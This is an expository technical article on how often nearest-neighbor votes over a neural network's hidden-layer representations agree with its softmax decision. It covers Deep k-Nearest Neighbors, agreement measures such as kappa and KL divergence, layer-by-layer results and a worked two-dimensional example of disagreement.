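# Agreement between hidden-layer neighbor votes and a network's softmax decision

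## How a neighbor vote and a softmax head classify the same input

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer, the softmax head, gives each class a probability, and the class with the highest probability is the softmax decision. That decision depends on a great many numerical weights, which are little help to a person who wants to know why the network called a picture a fox. One common way to explain the decision is to show the training examples that the network processed most similarly to the picture. If eight of the ten nearest examples are labeled "fox", the decision looks well founded.

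Counting the labels of the ten neighbors also yields a class, a method known as k-nearest neighbors classification. It uses the same network's internal data as the softmax head but calculates the class differently, so the two can disagree. When they do, a person inspecting the neighbors sees evidence for a class that the softmax head did not choose.

### The softmax head

A deep network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the numbers the previous layer produced. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, write it as a composition of functions, $f(x) = f_{l-1}(\dots f_1(f_0(x)))$. The list of numbers a layer produces for an input is the input's representation at that layer, so each input has one representation per layer. In an image classifier, the early layers typically represent shapes and colors, the later ones represent parts of objects, and the last hidden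 representation is abstract enough for a simple linear rule to separate the classes.

Call that last hidden representation $z$. The softmax head multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector $b$, which gives $h = Wz + b$, one number per class. These numbers are the logits, or class scores, and they can take any size and sign. The softmax formula, as Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, set it out, turns them into probabilities over the $c$ classes:

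$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{h_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{c} e^{h_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for fox, dog and cat are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.21. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Neither the exponential nor the division changes the order of the classes, so the class with the largest logit always has the highest probability.

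The head compares $z$ only with the rows of $W$, one weight vector per class. The training examples shaped those vectors and all the earlier layers, but once training ends, the network can classify inputs without the training set.

### The neighbor vote

A neighbor vote needs the training set at hand. Someone first runs every training example through the finished network and stores its representation at a chosen layer, together with its label. For a new input, the procedure takes the representation at the same layer, measures its distance to every stored one, keeps the $k$ closest and counts their labels. The most common label wins. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a compact definition: if $\pi(1), \pi(2), \dots$ lists the stored examples from nearest to farthest, the vote is

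$$\arg\max_{c} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{y_{\pi(i)} = c\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the $i$-th neighbor has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. Ties are a practical nuisance. Two classes can split an even $k$ equally, and three classes can each take one of three votes. The same paper treats a two-class tie as an abstention; other users will want a tie-breaking rule, since the softmax head almost never abstains in this way.

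The formula leaves several choices open, and each can change which class wins. The most obvious is the layer. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) uses the penultimate layer of a language model, where the vote starts from nearly the same information as the head, and averages over the words of the text to get one vector per input. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020) tested several layers and several ways of condensing a text into one vector. It uses the last layer's vector for a special marker that stands for the whole input, because that worked best.

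The neighbor vote also depends on how distance is measured. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, while cosine similarity compares only their directions. Take an input at (1, 1) and two stored examples at (3, 3) and (1, 0). The example at (1, 0) is nearer by Euclidean distance, at 1 against about 2.8, but (3, 3) is a perfect match by cosine similarity because it points in the same direction as the input. A coordinate with a large spread can dominate a Euclidean distance, so Rajani and colleagues subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation before they search for neighbors.

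A neighbor vote's accuracy can depend on the number of neighbors, $k$. *iStructTab* (2026) describes a network that classifies lesions from images combined with tabular data. A vote on the network's representations was right 79.1% of the time with one neighbor and 85.7% with twenty, compared with 85.17% for the softmax head. A vote with a single neighbor is noisy, and the gains from adding more probably flatten out past a moderate number. *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) used 75 neighbors per layer for text, and its results were robust to the choice of $k$. These accuracy figures don't show how often the vote and the softmax head agree, because two classifiers can both be right 85% of the time while making mistakes on different inputs.

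A neighbor vote can give closer neighbors more weight. *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026) gives each neighbor the weight $\exp(s/0.07)$, where $s$ is its cosine similarity to the input, so a neighbor with similarity 0.9 counts about four times as much as one with similarity 0.8. Card and colleagues let every training example vote, not just the $k$ nearest, with a weight that shrinks exponentially with its squared distance from the input.

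The last choice is which labels the vote counts. Papernot and McDaniel use the dataset labels, while Wallace and colleagues store the network's own predictions for the training examples. The two are the same wherever the network fits its training data, but if the network has not fit a mislabeled example, only the dataset label carries the annotator's error into the vote. A vote over predictions follows the network's behavior more closely, so it should match the softmax decision somewhat more often.

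### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

The best-known algorithm of this family, Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, avoids the choice of layer by using all of them. It finds the 75 nearest training examples separately at each layer, by cosine similarity, and pools the labels. For speed it relies on locality-sensitive hashing, a technique that sorts similar vectors into the same buckets and so looks only at likely candidates. (Wallace and colleagues gave up some of that speed for a more accurate search.)

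The algorithm then scores each candidate class by its nonconformity, which is the number of pooled neighbors that carry a different label. To determine whether a score is high or low, it uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for judging how well a new case fits with earlier ones. Papernot and McDaniel set aside several hundred labeled examples not used in training, called the calibration set, and compute the nonconformity of each with its true label. The empirical p-value of a candidate class is the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least as large as the candidate's. The algorithm predicts the class with the largest p-value.

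Suppose four layers with 75 neighbors each give 300 votes, and an input draws 210 for fox, 60 for dog and 30 for cat. The nonconformity scores are then 90, 240 and 270. If 150 of 750 calibration examples score 90 or more, fox has a p-value of 0.20. If 15 score 240 or more, dog has a p-value of 0.02, and cat's is no higher. The algorithm predicts fox with a credibility of 0.20, which is the highest p-value, and a confidence of 0.98, which is one minus the second-highest.

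More votes always mean lower nonconformity, and lower nonconformity never means a smaller p-value. Apart from ties, the class with the most pooled votes therefore wins, and the conformal step changes only the number reported with it. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so some class always gets at least an equal share, even when the input resembles nothing in the training data. The p-values don't have to sum to 1 and can all be close to zero. When Papernot and McDaniel gave pictures of letters to a network trained on handwritten digits, the softmax probability of the chosen class averaged 33% and the credibility averaged 6%.

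The neighbor vote and the softmax head can also choose different classes. The vote counts neighbors from every layer equally, whereas the softmax head uses only the final hidden representation. On ordinary test images, the vote's accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the network's on all three of Papernot and McDaniel's datasets. On digit images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes small changes to an image so that a network misclassifies it, the softmax decision was right for 0.7% and the pooled vote for 94.4%. The two must therefore have chosen different classes for more than nine in ten of those images. Papernot and McDaniel's explanation is that in the first layers the altered images still lay among training examples of their original class.

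The algorithm remains in use. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) applies it to choosing radio beams in wireless networks, and *DANCE* (2026) uses a one-layer version, again with 75 neighbors, as one of its baselines.

### Which of the two decides

When one network has two classifiers, the designer has to choose which one's output the system acts on.

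A neighbor vote can replace the softmax head, as in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and the "wrapper boxes" of Su and colleagues, who train a language model as usual and then pass its representations to a nearest-neighbor classifier or another simple method. When the vote decides the output, the neighbors are the examples that produced it. Su and colleagues point out that showing only some of them can still mislead. If five neighbors are labeled fox, fox, dog, dog and dog, from nearest to farthest, the vote is for dog, but a display of the nearest two shows only foxes. Replacing the head may also reduce accuracy. *GraphNNK* (2026) tests a neighbor-based classifier for graphs that lists each contributing training example and its weight. This classifier generally did worse than a trained linear layer when both used the final training checkpoint.

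A classifier can also combine the vote and the head. Rajani and colleagues, for example, use the neighbors only when the softmax probability is low.

In some systems, the softmax head alone decides the class, and the neighbors are shown beside its decision as an explanation. This use of a hidden layer goes back to 1999, when Caruana and colleagues proposed it for a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. According to *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), the system computed the Euclidean distance between a patient's hidden-layer activations and those of every training patient, then presented the closest patients as the explanation. The 1999 paper gave no detailed results and reported no trials with users. Around the same time, a Korean group also paired a network with neighbors, but found them by comparing input features, weighted by their importance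 to the network. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, refined the weighting. They varied the input slightly, recorded how the black box's output changed, and gave more weight in the search to the features that most affected the prediction near that input.

Keane and Kenny call these pairings twin-systems because the network makes the predictions and the retrieved cases explain them. They found only 21 distinct twin-systems, and fewer than five of the papers they examined adequately tested whether the cases helped people understand the model. A newer twin-system, *NObSP* (2026), retrieves training examples whose features contributed in similar proportions to the predicted class and presents them as the explanation.

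The problem with this arrangement is that the displayed examples explain a classifier that did not make the decision. Su and colleagues say of their own method that the examples explain the wrapper box, "*not* the original neural model", and that the two can give different predictions. Card and colleagues call inspecting a softmax model's nearest neighbors "only an approximation". Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, thinks using the neighbors as a surrogate model is defensible because most learning methods are more likely to put two similar objects in the same class than to separate them. Hüllermeier acknowledges that there are exceptions, and one would expect to find them among inputs close to a class boundary.

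How much a disagreement between the neighbor vote and the softmax decision matters depends on what the neighbors are for. Keane and Kenny draw on an older distinction between explaining how a system reached its answer and explaining why the answer is a good one. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) concerns the second kind of explanation. An analyst who receives a fraud alert from a black-box model also sees similar past cases with their true outcomes, and uses them to judge whether to trust the alert. Those cases are informative whatever the model computed, and a mismatch is a useful warning. But neighbors that mostly point to "legitimate" don't explain how the model arrived at "fraud".

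A display of nearest training images can also hide a mismatch between the neighbor vote and the softmax decision if the images come only from the predicted class. Papernot and McDaniel examined a widely used image network that classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". They retrieved the ten training images from that class that were nearest in the last hidden layer. These showed seven black and three white basketball players, with a ball in the air much like the football. Papernot and McDaniel conjectured that the ball had contributed to the prediction, and when they cropped it out, the network's answer changed to "racket". But a vote among these ten images could only have agreed with the network's original prediction, and the images don't show whether a search across all classes would have returned basketball players.

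## How agreement is measured and how high it is

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which the neighbor vote and the softmax decision name the same class. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, write it as a probability:

$$P_{SAME} = p\big(f_{kNN}(s) = f_{DNN}(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is an input, $f_{kNN}(s)$ is the class that wins the vote and $f_{DNN}(s)$ is the softmax decision. The formula doesn't use the true label, so the two classifiers agree if they choose the same wrong class and disagree if they choose different wrong classes.

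To estimate the agreement rate, a researcher runs both classifiers on a set of test inputs and counts how often their predictions match. Many papers that add a neighbor vote to a network report only the accuracy of each classifier, and similar accuracies are easy to mistake for agreement.

### What two accuracies reveal about agreement

The accuracies of two classifiers limit how often they can agree but don't determine the exact rate. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives the limits in terms of the error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$. The smallest possible disagreement is $|e_1 - e_2|$, which occurs when the worse classifier makes all the better one's mistakes, with the same wrong classes, and they differ only on its extra mistakes. The largest possible disagreement is $e_1 + e_2$, or 100% if the sum exceeds that. If the sum doesn't exceed 100%,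 disagreement is largest when the classifiers never err on the same input, so that every mistake is a disagreement.

Papernot and McDaniel tested their pooled vote on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. The network was right 90.6% of the time and the vote 90.9%. Based on these accuracies alone, the two could have agreed on anywhere from 81.5% to 99.7% of the images.

The table shows the same calculation for Papernot and McDaniel's other datasets and for some results from *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022). That paper compared the softmax head of a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with a vote among 20 neighbors found using the same network's features. All figures are percentages.

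| Test images | Network accuracy | Vote accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 93.4 | 93.6 | 87.0 | 99.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.6 | 90.9 | 81.5 | 99.7 |
| CUB (bird species) | 85.83 | 85.46 | 71.3 | 99.6 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 76.13 | 74.77 | 50.9 | 98.6 |
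| Adversarial Patch (images with a patch designed to fool networks) | 55.04 | 59.30 | 14.3 | 95.7 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 36.17 | 36.18 | 0 | 99.99 |

The limits on agreement are narrow only when both classifiers are almost always right. On ImageNet-R, the two accuracies differ by 0.01 points, yet the agreement rate could still be almost anything. In the Adversarial Patch row, the vote was 4.26 points more accurate than the network, so the two must have named different classes for at least 4.26% of the images.

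Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) also compare accuracies in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on three datasets and ran a neighbor vote by cosine similarity on each of its 20 convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the vote at layer 16 or 19 matched the network's accuracy, but the vote at layer 15 was much less accurate. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the vote was often more accurate than the network, and the middle layers gave the highest accuracy.

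Dong and colleagues describe the retrieved examples as "aligned with model predictions", but the accuracies they report can't establish that. The improvements are slight evidence against it, because a vote that is one percentage point more accurate than the network must disagree with it on at least 1% of inputs. That disagreement is useful if the vote is going to replace the softmax head, but it's a drawback if the neighbors are supposed to explain what the head decided.

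Measuring agreement directly takes little extra work. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) measures it for a different kind of stand-in, a second graph network that imitates the first. It does so because two networks with similar accuracy can still make different decisions on individual cases. The two networks agreed on 93.5%, 80.3% and 82.8% of the test graphs in three datasets. At 80% agreement, the explanation concerns a different decision from the one the original network made for one graph in five.

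### Agreement on the network's mistakes

A high agreement rate can hide poor agreement on the inputs that the network gets wrong, which are often the ones a person most wants explained. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, the network and the vote are each right on 950 and name the same class on 960. Their agreement on the network's 50 errors then depends on how many of the 40 disagreements fall among those errors.

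If all 40 disagreements fall among the network's 50 mistakes, and each time the vote gives a wrong class different from the network's, then the vote repeats only 10 of the 50 mistakes. The vote repeats the most mistakes, 30 of the 50, when it corrects 20 and makes 20 new ones elsewhere. So with 95% accuracy for both classifiers and 96% agreement, the vote repeats between 20% and 60% of the network's errors.

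In general, if the network's error rate is $e$ and the agreement rate is $A$, the vote repeats at least this share of the network's mistakes:

$$1 - \frac{1 - A}{e}$$

When the result is negative, the agreement rate doesn't guarantee that the vote repeats any of the network's mistakes. For a network with a 5% error rate, agreement must exceed 95% to guarantee any repeated mistakes, and it must reach 99.5% to guarantee that the vote repeats at least nine in ten. The more accurate the network, the less we can infer about its mistakes from a given agreement rate. A researcher who has both sets of decisions can avoid this problem by computing the agreement rate on the network's mistakes alone.

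### Correcting for chance

Two accurate classifiers often agree simply because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that measures of model similarity have to adjust for this, since otherwise accurate models look more alike than they are. If the network and the vote are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 90.25% of inputs. An agreement rate of 96% should therefore be compared with 90.25% rather than with zero.

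The usual correction is Cohen's kappa (named after a different Cohen), which compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Researchers use it in two ways, which can produce very different results.

One version of kappa compares the predicted classes. $P_o$ is the ordinary agreement rate, and $P_e$ is the rate that two classifiers would reach if each assigned classes at random in its usual proportions. With ten equally common classes, $P_e$ is only 10%, so 96% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.96 and the correction hardly matters. It matters a great deal when one class dominates. If the softmax head and the neighbor vote each flag ten of 1,000 card payments as fraud, but only one payment is on both lists, the agreement rate is 98.2% and kappa is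 0.09.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows how far percent agreement and kappa can diverge. It compares two automatic judges of whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. On one type of prompt, the judges agreed in 56.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.06. On another, they agreed in only 50.9% of cases, but kappa was higher, at 0.11.

The other version of kappa uses only whether each classifier was right or wrong. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image networks in scientific fields, defines $P_o$ as the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. It computes the chance level from their accuracies $P_i$ and $P_j$ as $P_e = P_i P_j + (1-P_i)(1-P_j)$.

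This version of kappa is a poor fit for neighbor explanations. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs with 40 disagreements, $P_e$ is 0.905. In the favorable arrangement, the vote repeats 30 of the network's 50 mistakes and kappa is about 0.58. In the unfavorable one, both classifiers are wrong on the same 50 inputs, so kappa is a perfect 1, even though the vote names the network's class for only 10 of them. Anyone looking at the neighbors of the other 40 would see evidence for a different class.

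*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) points out that kappa also depends heavily on the gap in accuracy between the two classifiers. If the vote is 90% accurate and the network is 95% accurate, kappa computed on whether each is right or wrong can't exceed about 0.64, even if the two differ on just 5% of inputs. For most purposes, the overall agreement rate and the agreement rate on the network's errors are easier to interpret.

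### Comparing vote shares with probabilities

The agreement rate ignores how close each decision was. Six votes out of ten count the same as ten out of ten. To compare the whole distribution of votes with the whole set of softmax probabilities, Cohen and colleagues turn to a standard measure from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short:

$$\sum_i p_i \,(\log p_i - \log q_i)$$

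Here, $p_i$ is the share of votes for class $i$ and $q_i$ is the softmax probability of that class. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Classes without votes add nothing to the sum, but if $p$ and $q$ were swapped, a single class without votes would make the divergence infinite.

The divergence can be small when the decisions differ and larger when they match. If 51 of 100 neighbors are foxes and 49 are dogs, while the softmax head gives fox 49% and dog 51%, the decisions differ, but the divergence is less than 0.001 (with natural logarithms). If 90 neighbors are foxes and 10 are dogs, and the head gives fox 55% and dog 45%, the decisions match, but the divergence is about 0.29.

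Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, asked whether softmax probabilities follow the mix of labels among an input's neighbors. They first tested this indirectly, by corrupting training labels. If 30% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are replaced by classes drawn at random, the correct class should keep about 73% of the labels in a typical neighborhood, and each other class should have about 3%. Networks trained on such data gave softmax probabilities close to those shares. When each corrupted label was instead changed to one particular alternative class, most of the remaining probability went to that class. These were typical values over many test images, so they didn't show that the probabilities matched the neighbors' labels for each image.

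Drory and colleagues later made a direct comparison on a small convolutional network trained on clean CIFAR-10 data. For each test image, they measured the chi-square distance between the softmax output and the label shares of the nearest training images in the 256-dimensional layer before the head. The median distance was 0.143. In its common form, the chi-square distance is the sum of $(p_i - q_i)^2/(p_i + q_i)$ over the classes, and 0.143 is the distance between a unanimous vote and a softmax output that gives the same class about 87%. Some versions halve the sum, which changes the 87% to about 75%.

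Drory and colleagues judge the distributions to be very close, but their figure is a best case because, for each test image, they tried neighborhoods of 10 to 300 training images and kept the size that brought the vote shares closest to the softmax output. An explanation system would normally fix the number of neighbors in advance, so the typical distance between its vote shares and the softmax output would be at least as large.

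### Whether to count labels or predictions

The same neighbors can produce agreement or disagreement with the softmax decision, depending on whether the vote counts dataset labels or the network's own predictions. ImageNet has separate classes for bighorn sheep and rams, but according to *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025), the "ram" class contains wild bighorns as well as domestic sheep. Suppose that a network classifies a photograph as "bighorn", and that six of its ten nearest training images are labeled "ram" and four "bighorn". Four of the six images labeled "ram" actually show bighorns, and the network classifies them as "bighorn". Its predictions for the other six neighbors match their labels. The vote over labels is then six to four for "ram", which counts as a disagreement, while the network's predictions favor "bighorn" by eight to two and count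 as an agreement.

A label vote measures whether the training data support the decision, while a prediction vote measures whether the network treats similar inputs alike. The two differ most on systematic mistakes. If a network classifies foxes in snow as dogs, even in the training set, the prediction vote will agree with the mistake and the label vote will contradict it. Agreement based on predictions can therefore be high even for decisions that the labeled data don't support at all.

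Once a network fits its training set perfectly, it no longer matters whether neighbors vote with their true labels or the network's predicted labels, because the two are identical. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) trained such a network on CIFAR-10, with 100% training accuracy and 83.7% test accuracy. Perfect fits are common on small benchmarks like this one and probably less common on large datasets with noisy labels.

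Some measures skip the majority vote. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) computes the share of each test input's $k$ nearest neighbors that the model puts in the same class as the input, then averages these shares. The model is a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic method, but the measure would work equally well for a deep network. The measure's values aren't comparable with majority-vote agreement rates. If six of every input's ten neighbors match the input's predicted class, this measure gives 0.6, whereas the majority-vote agreement rate would be 1.

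### Near-total agreement in deep networks

Cohen and colleagues made the strongest claim about agreement, concluding that deep classifiers approximate a nearest-neighbor decision in their last hidden layer. They compared softmax decisions with votes among 30 neighbors in that layer for three networks, Wide-ResNet 28-10 (a deep image network), LeNet (a small early one) and a network with a single hidden layer of 640 units. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The agreement rate rose during training and was higher in deeper networks, ending at roughly 100% in the deep ones.

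They report these rates as curves, and "roughly 100%" is too imprecise to show how many of the network's mistakes the vote must repeat. If a network is right 95% of the time, 99.5% agreement means the vote repeats at least nine in ten of its mistakes, while 97% agreement guarantees only four in ten.

Cohen and colleagues also fitted a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes, and a logistic regression, which has much the same form as a softmax head. Both matched the softmax decisions with very high probability too. Several quite different rules therefore give nearly the same answers when applied to the last hidden representation, so the high agreement is not enough to single out the neighbor vote as a description of how the network decides.

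The softmax output's similarity to the nearest-neighbor vote weakened on test images when the network memorized its training data without learning to generalize. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones. A large network can memorize these, but Gu and Tresp found that it then does no better than chance on CIFAR-10 test images. As the Wide-ResNet reached 100% accuracy on its random labels, the KL divergence between the vote and the softmax output fell toward zero on the training images. On the test images, it rose and then leveled off. The effect was clear for the neighbor vote but only occasional for the support vector machine and the logistic regression.

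Ordinary overfitting produced a milder version of this effect. Cohen and colleagues trained the Wide-ResNet on only part of the training set and removed two standard safeguards (random alterations of the training images and a penalty on large weights). The divergences for training and test images followed the same trend until the network memorized its training set, then separated. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the test divergence rose slightly. On CIFAR-100, the separation began earlier, at about 90% training accuracy.

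Cohen and colleagues take these results to mean that a network resembles a neighbor vote on new data only when it generalizes well. However, they measured divergence in these experiments, not the agreement rate. An overfitted network tends to give extreme probabilities, which lie far from a divided vote even when both favor the same class. The experiments therefore show that the probabilities and vote shares moved apart, but not how many decisions changed. The choice between using labels or predictions in the vote can't explain this divergence, because a network that has memorized its training set predicts every label in it, including random ones.

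### Agreement from layer to layer

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, give exact figures for individual layers. They took 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with equal numbers from every class, found the nearest training image to each by cosine distance, and compared its class with the network's prediction. The MNIST network was their own design, and the CIFAR-10 network was a Wide-ResNet.

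| Dataset | Layer, from input to output | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | First convolution | 0.962 |
| MNIST | Second convolution, after pooling | 0.977 |
| MNIST | Third convolution | 0.979 |
| MNIST | Fourth convolution, after pooling | 0.983 |
| MNIST | First fully connected layer | 0.995 |
| MNIST | Second fully connected layer | 0.997 |
| MNIST | Last fully connected layer | 0.998 |
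| CIFAR-10 | First convolution | 0.328 |
| CIFAR-10 | After the three main blocks | 0.756 |
| CIFAR-10 | After the final averaging step | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last fully connected layer | 0.881 |

Agreement rises with depth in both networks. At the first layer, it is 0.962 on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the vote matches the network for only a third of the images. The high MNIST figure mostly reflects an easy dataset. Drory and colleagues note that a neighbor vote classifies MNIST well even on raw pixels, so a vote on almost any representation will usually find the right digit, and so will the network. CIFAR-10 is the better test because pixel similarity is a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

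Yadav and Chaudhuri use these figures to choose the last layer for their explanations, because its vote agrees most often with the network's prediction. But 0.881 is rather low for an explanation method. Someone who looked up the nearest training image for each prediction would find an example from another class about one time in eight. With 1,000 test images, the margin of error is around two percentage points, so the rise from 0.877 to 0.881 may be noise. The 0.998 for MNIST corresponds to two disagreements.

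### Agreement after the softmax layer

The highest figures come from a check that Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) ran for another purpose in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. They were studying an input's prediction depth, the earliest layer at which the neighbor vote matches the network's final class and continues to match it at every later layer. Average depth was smallest for a dataset of clothing pictures, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is roughly how a person would rank the tasks from easiest to hardest.

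This definition fails if the vote still disagrees with the network's decision after the last layer. Baldock and colleagues therefore checked how often a 30-neighbor vote after the softmax layer differed from the softmax decision. They had trained 275 networks for each combination of three architectures and four datasets. They found no mismatches in the large majority of networks, and the mismatch rate was always below 1 in 10,000.

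High accuracy can't explain this agreement, because the networks' accuracy ranged from 95% on SVHN to 29% for the weakest architecture on CIFAR-100. That architecture was wrong on 71% of inputs, yet the vote agreed with it more than 99.99% of the time, so the vote must have repeated practically all of its mistakes.

The agreement is near-perfect because the vote is taken after the softmax layer, where the representation of an input is its list of class probabilities. If a picture has a probability of 0.97 for fox, its nearest neighbors are training pictures with similar lists, which the network also classifies as foxes. If the network fits its training data, those pictures are also labeled "fox". The vote can differ from the network only near a tie or where the training labels differ from the predictions. Finding neighbors here is almost the same as reading the output, so the agreement is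 little evidence about hidden layers.

### Why the CIFAR-10 figures differ

All three studies of agreement used CIFAR-10. They found rates of roughly 100% (Cohen and colleagues), at most 88.1% (Yadav and Chaudhuri), and over 99.99% (Baldock and colleagues). The choice of layer explains the rate in Baldock and colleagues. The gap between the other two studies is harder to explain, because both used a Wide-ResNet.

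One difference is the number of neighbors, which was 30 in one case and one in the other. Suppose each neighbor of a difficult image has an 80% chance of belonging to the class the network chose, independently of the others. A single neighbor then agrees with the network 80% of the time, while the majority of 30 neighbors agrees with it more than 99.9% of the time. Real neighbors aren't independent, so a larger vote helps less in practice, but the benefit can still be substantial, as it was for the *iStructTab* skin-lesion network. Its one-neighbor vote was about six points less accurate than its softmax head, so the two must have disagreed on at least about 6% of the images. With 20 neighbors, the accuracies imply a minimum disagreement of only about 0.5%.

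Other results suggest that the number of neighbors matters mainly when it is very small. Baldock and colleagues tried 3, 10 and 30 neighbors on one CIFAR-10 network, and the vote's accuracy changed no more than it did between training runs. Dong and colleagues found that the choice of layer affected accuracy much more than the number of neighbors did.

The networks probably differed in accuracy too. Yadav and Chaudhuri don't give accuracies, but another of their experiments suggests that their network was relatively weak. When they removed an image's nearest neighbor from the training data and retrained the network, the prediction changed for 21.2% of CIFAR-10 test images. At least one of the two networks must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates average at least 10.6%, compared with about 4% for a well-trained Wide-ResNet. A weaker network is likely to leave more images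 close to a boundary between classes, where a single neighbor is least reliable.

The layer seems to matter little in this comparison, since Yadav and Chaudhuri's rate was already 0.877 just before the last layer. The effect of the distance measure is unclear, because Yadav and Chaudhuri used cosine distance throughout and neither study varied the distance while keeping everything else fixed. The single neighbor and the weaker network are the most plausible reasons for the gap, but only an experiment that changed one factor at a time could show how much each contributes.

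### Newer models

All of these agreement rates date from 2018 to 2021 and come from networks trained from start to finish on small images. The 2025 and 2026 literature appears to have no comparable figures for vision transformers, classifiers built on pretrained encoders (networks trained once on a large collection and then reused for many tasks), or classifiers based on language models. Several recent papers measure something similar, but not this agreement rate.

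*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) compares the neighborhoods that three pretrained encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer called ViT-21K, produce for each of 10,000 images. Each encoder has a linear classifier on top. When the encoders shared fewer than 10% of their 50 nearest training images on average, all three classifiers were right for 24.1% of the images. When they shared at least 40%, all three were right for 68.3%. Neighbors and decisions are evidently related in these models, but overlap between different encoders' neighbors doesn't show how often a vote among CLIP's neighbors would match the classifier on top of CLIP.

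*Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* runs neighbor votes on the image representations of models trained on pictures and text together. It reports accuracy, which was highest with 7 to 11 neighbors. For language models, *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measures how often the output layer agrees with a rule that picks the class with the nearest mean, rather than with a vote among individual examples.

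The older rates may not carry over to pretrained encoders. A neighbor vote depends on how well the encoder groups each class together, and an encoder that hasn't been trained on the task hasn't been specifically trained to group that task's classes. The bird-species results in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* show how large the effect can be. A vote among labeled bird pictures was right 54.7% of the time with features from a network trained on ImageNet's general photographs, and 85.5% of the time with features from a network trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

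## Why the two decisions usually coincide and when they can differ

The softmax head and the neighbor vote divide the same space of representations in different ways. The head's boundaries are flat. If $w_i$ is its weight vector for class $i$ and $b_i$ its bias, classes $i$ and $j$ have equal logits where

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot z + (b_i - b_j) = 0$$

The softmax boundary between two classes is a straight line if representations have two coordinates and a flat surface if they have more. The neighbor vote's boundary has no fixed shape because it depends on the training examples closest to it. A few unusual examples can therefore bend it in one place and leave the rest unchanged.

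The neighbor vote and the softmax give the same class to an input deep inside a large group of foxes. They can differ near the edge of a group, especially where the softmax head's boundary lies much closer to one class than to the other.

### A disagreement in two dimensions

In this example, a head has two classes, A and B, with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no biases. The logit for A is the first coordinate and the logit for B is the second, so the boundary is the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal. The head correctly classifies all six training examples, three from each class. The table compares these examples with a new input at (2.2, 2.0).

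| Training example | Class | Euclidean distance to the input | Cosine similarity to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | A | 2.06 | 0.881 |
| (5, 1) | A | 2.97 | 0.857 |
| (6, 2) | A | 3.80 | 0.915 |
| (1, 2) | B | 1.20 | 0.933 |
| (1.5, 2.5) | B | 0.86 | 0.958 |
| (2, 3) | B | 1.02 | 0.970 |

The input's logits are 2.2 for A and 2.0 for B, so the softmax decision is A, with a probability of 0.55. But the three nearest neighbors by either measure all belong to B, so the neighbor vote is B.

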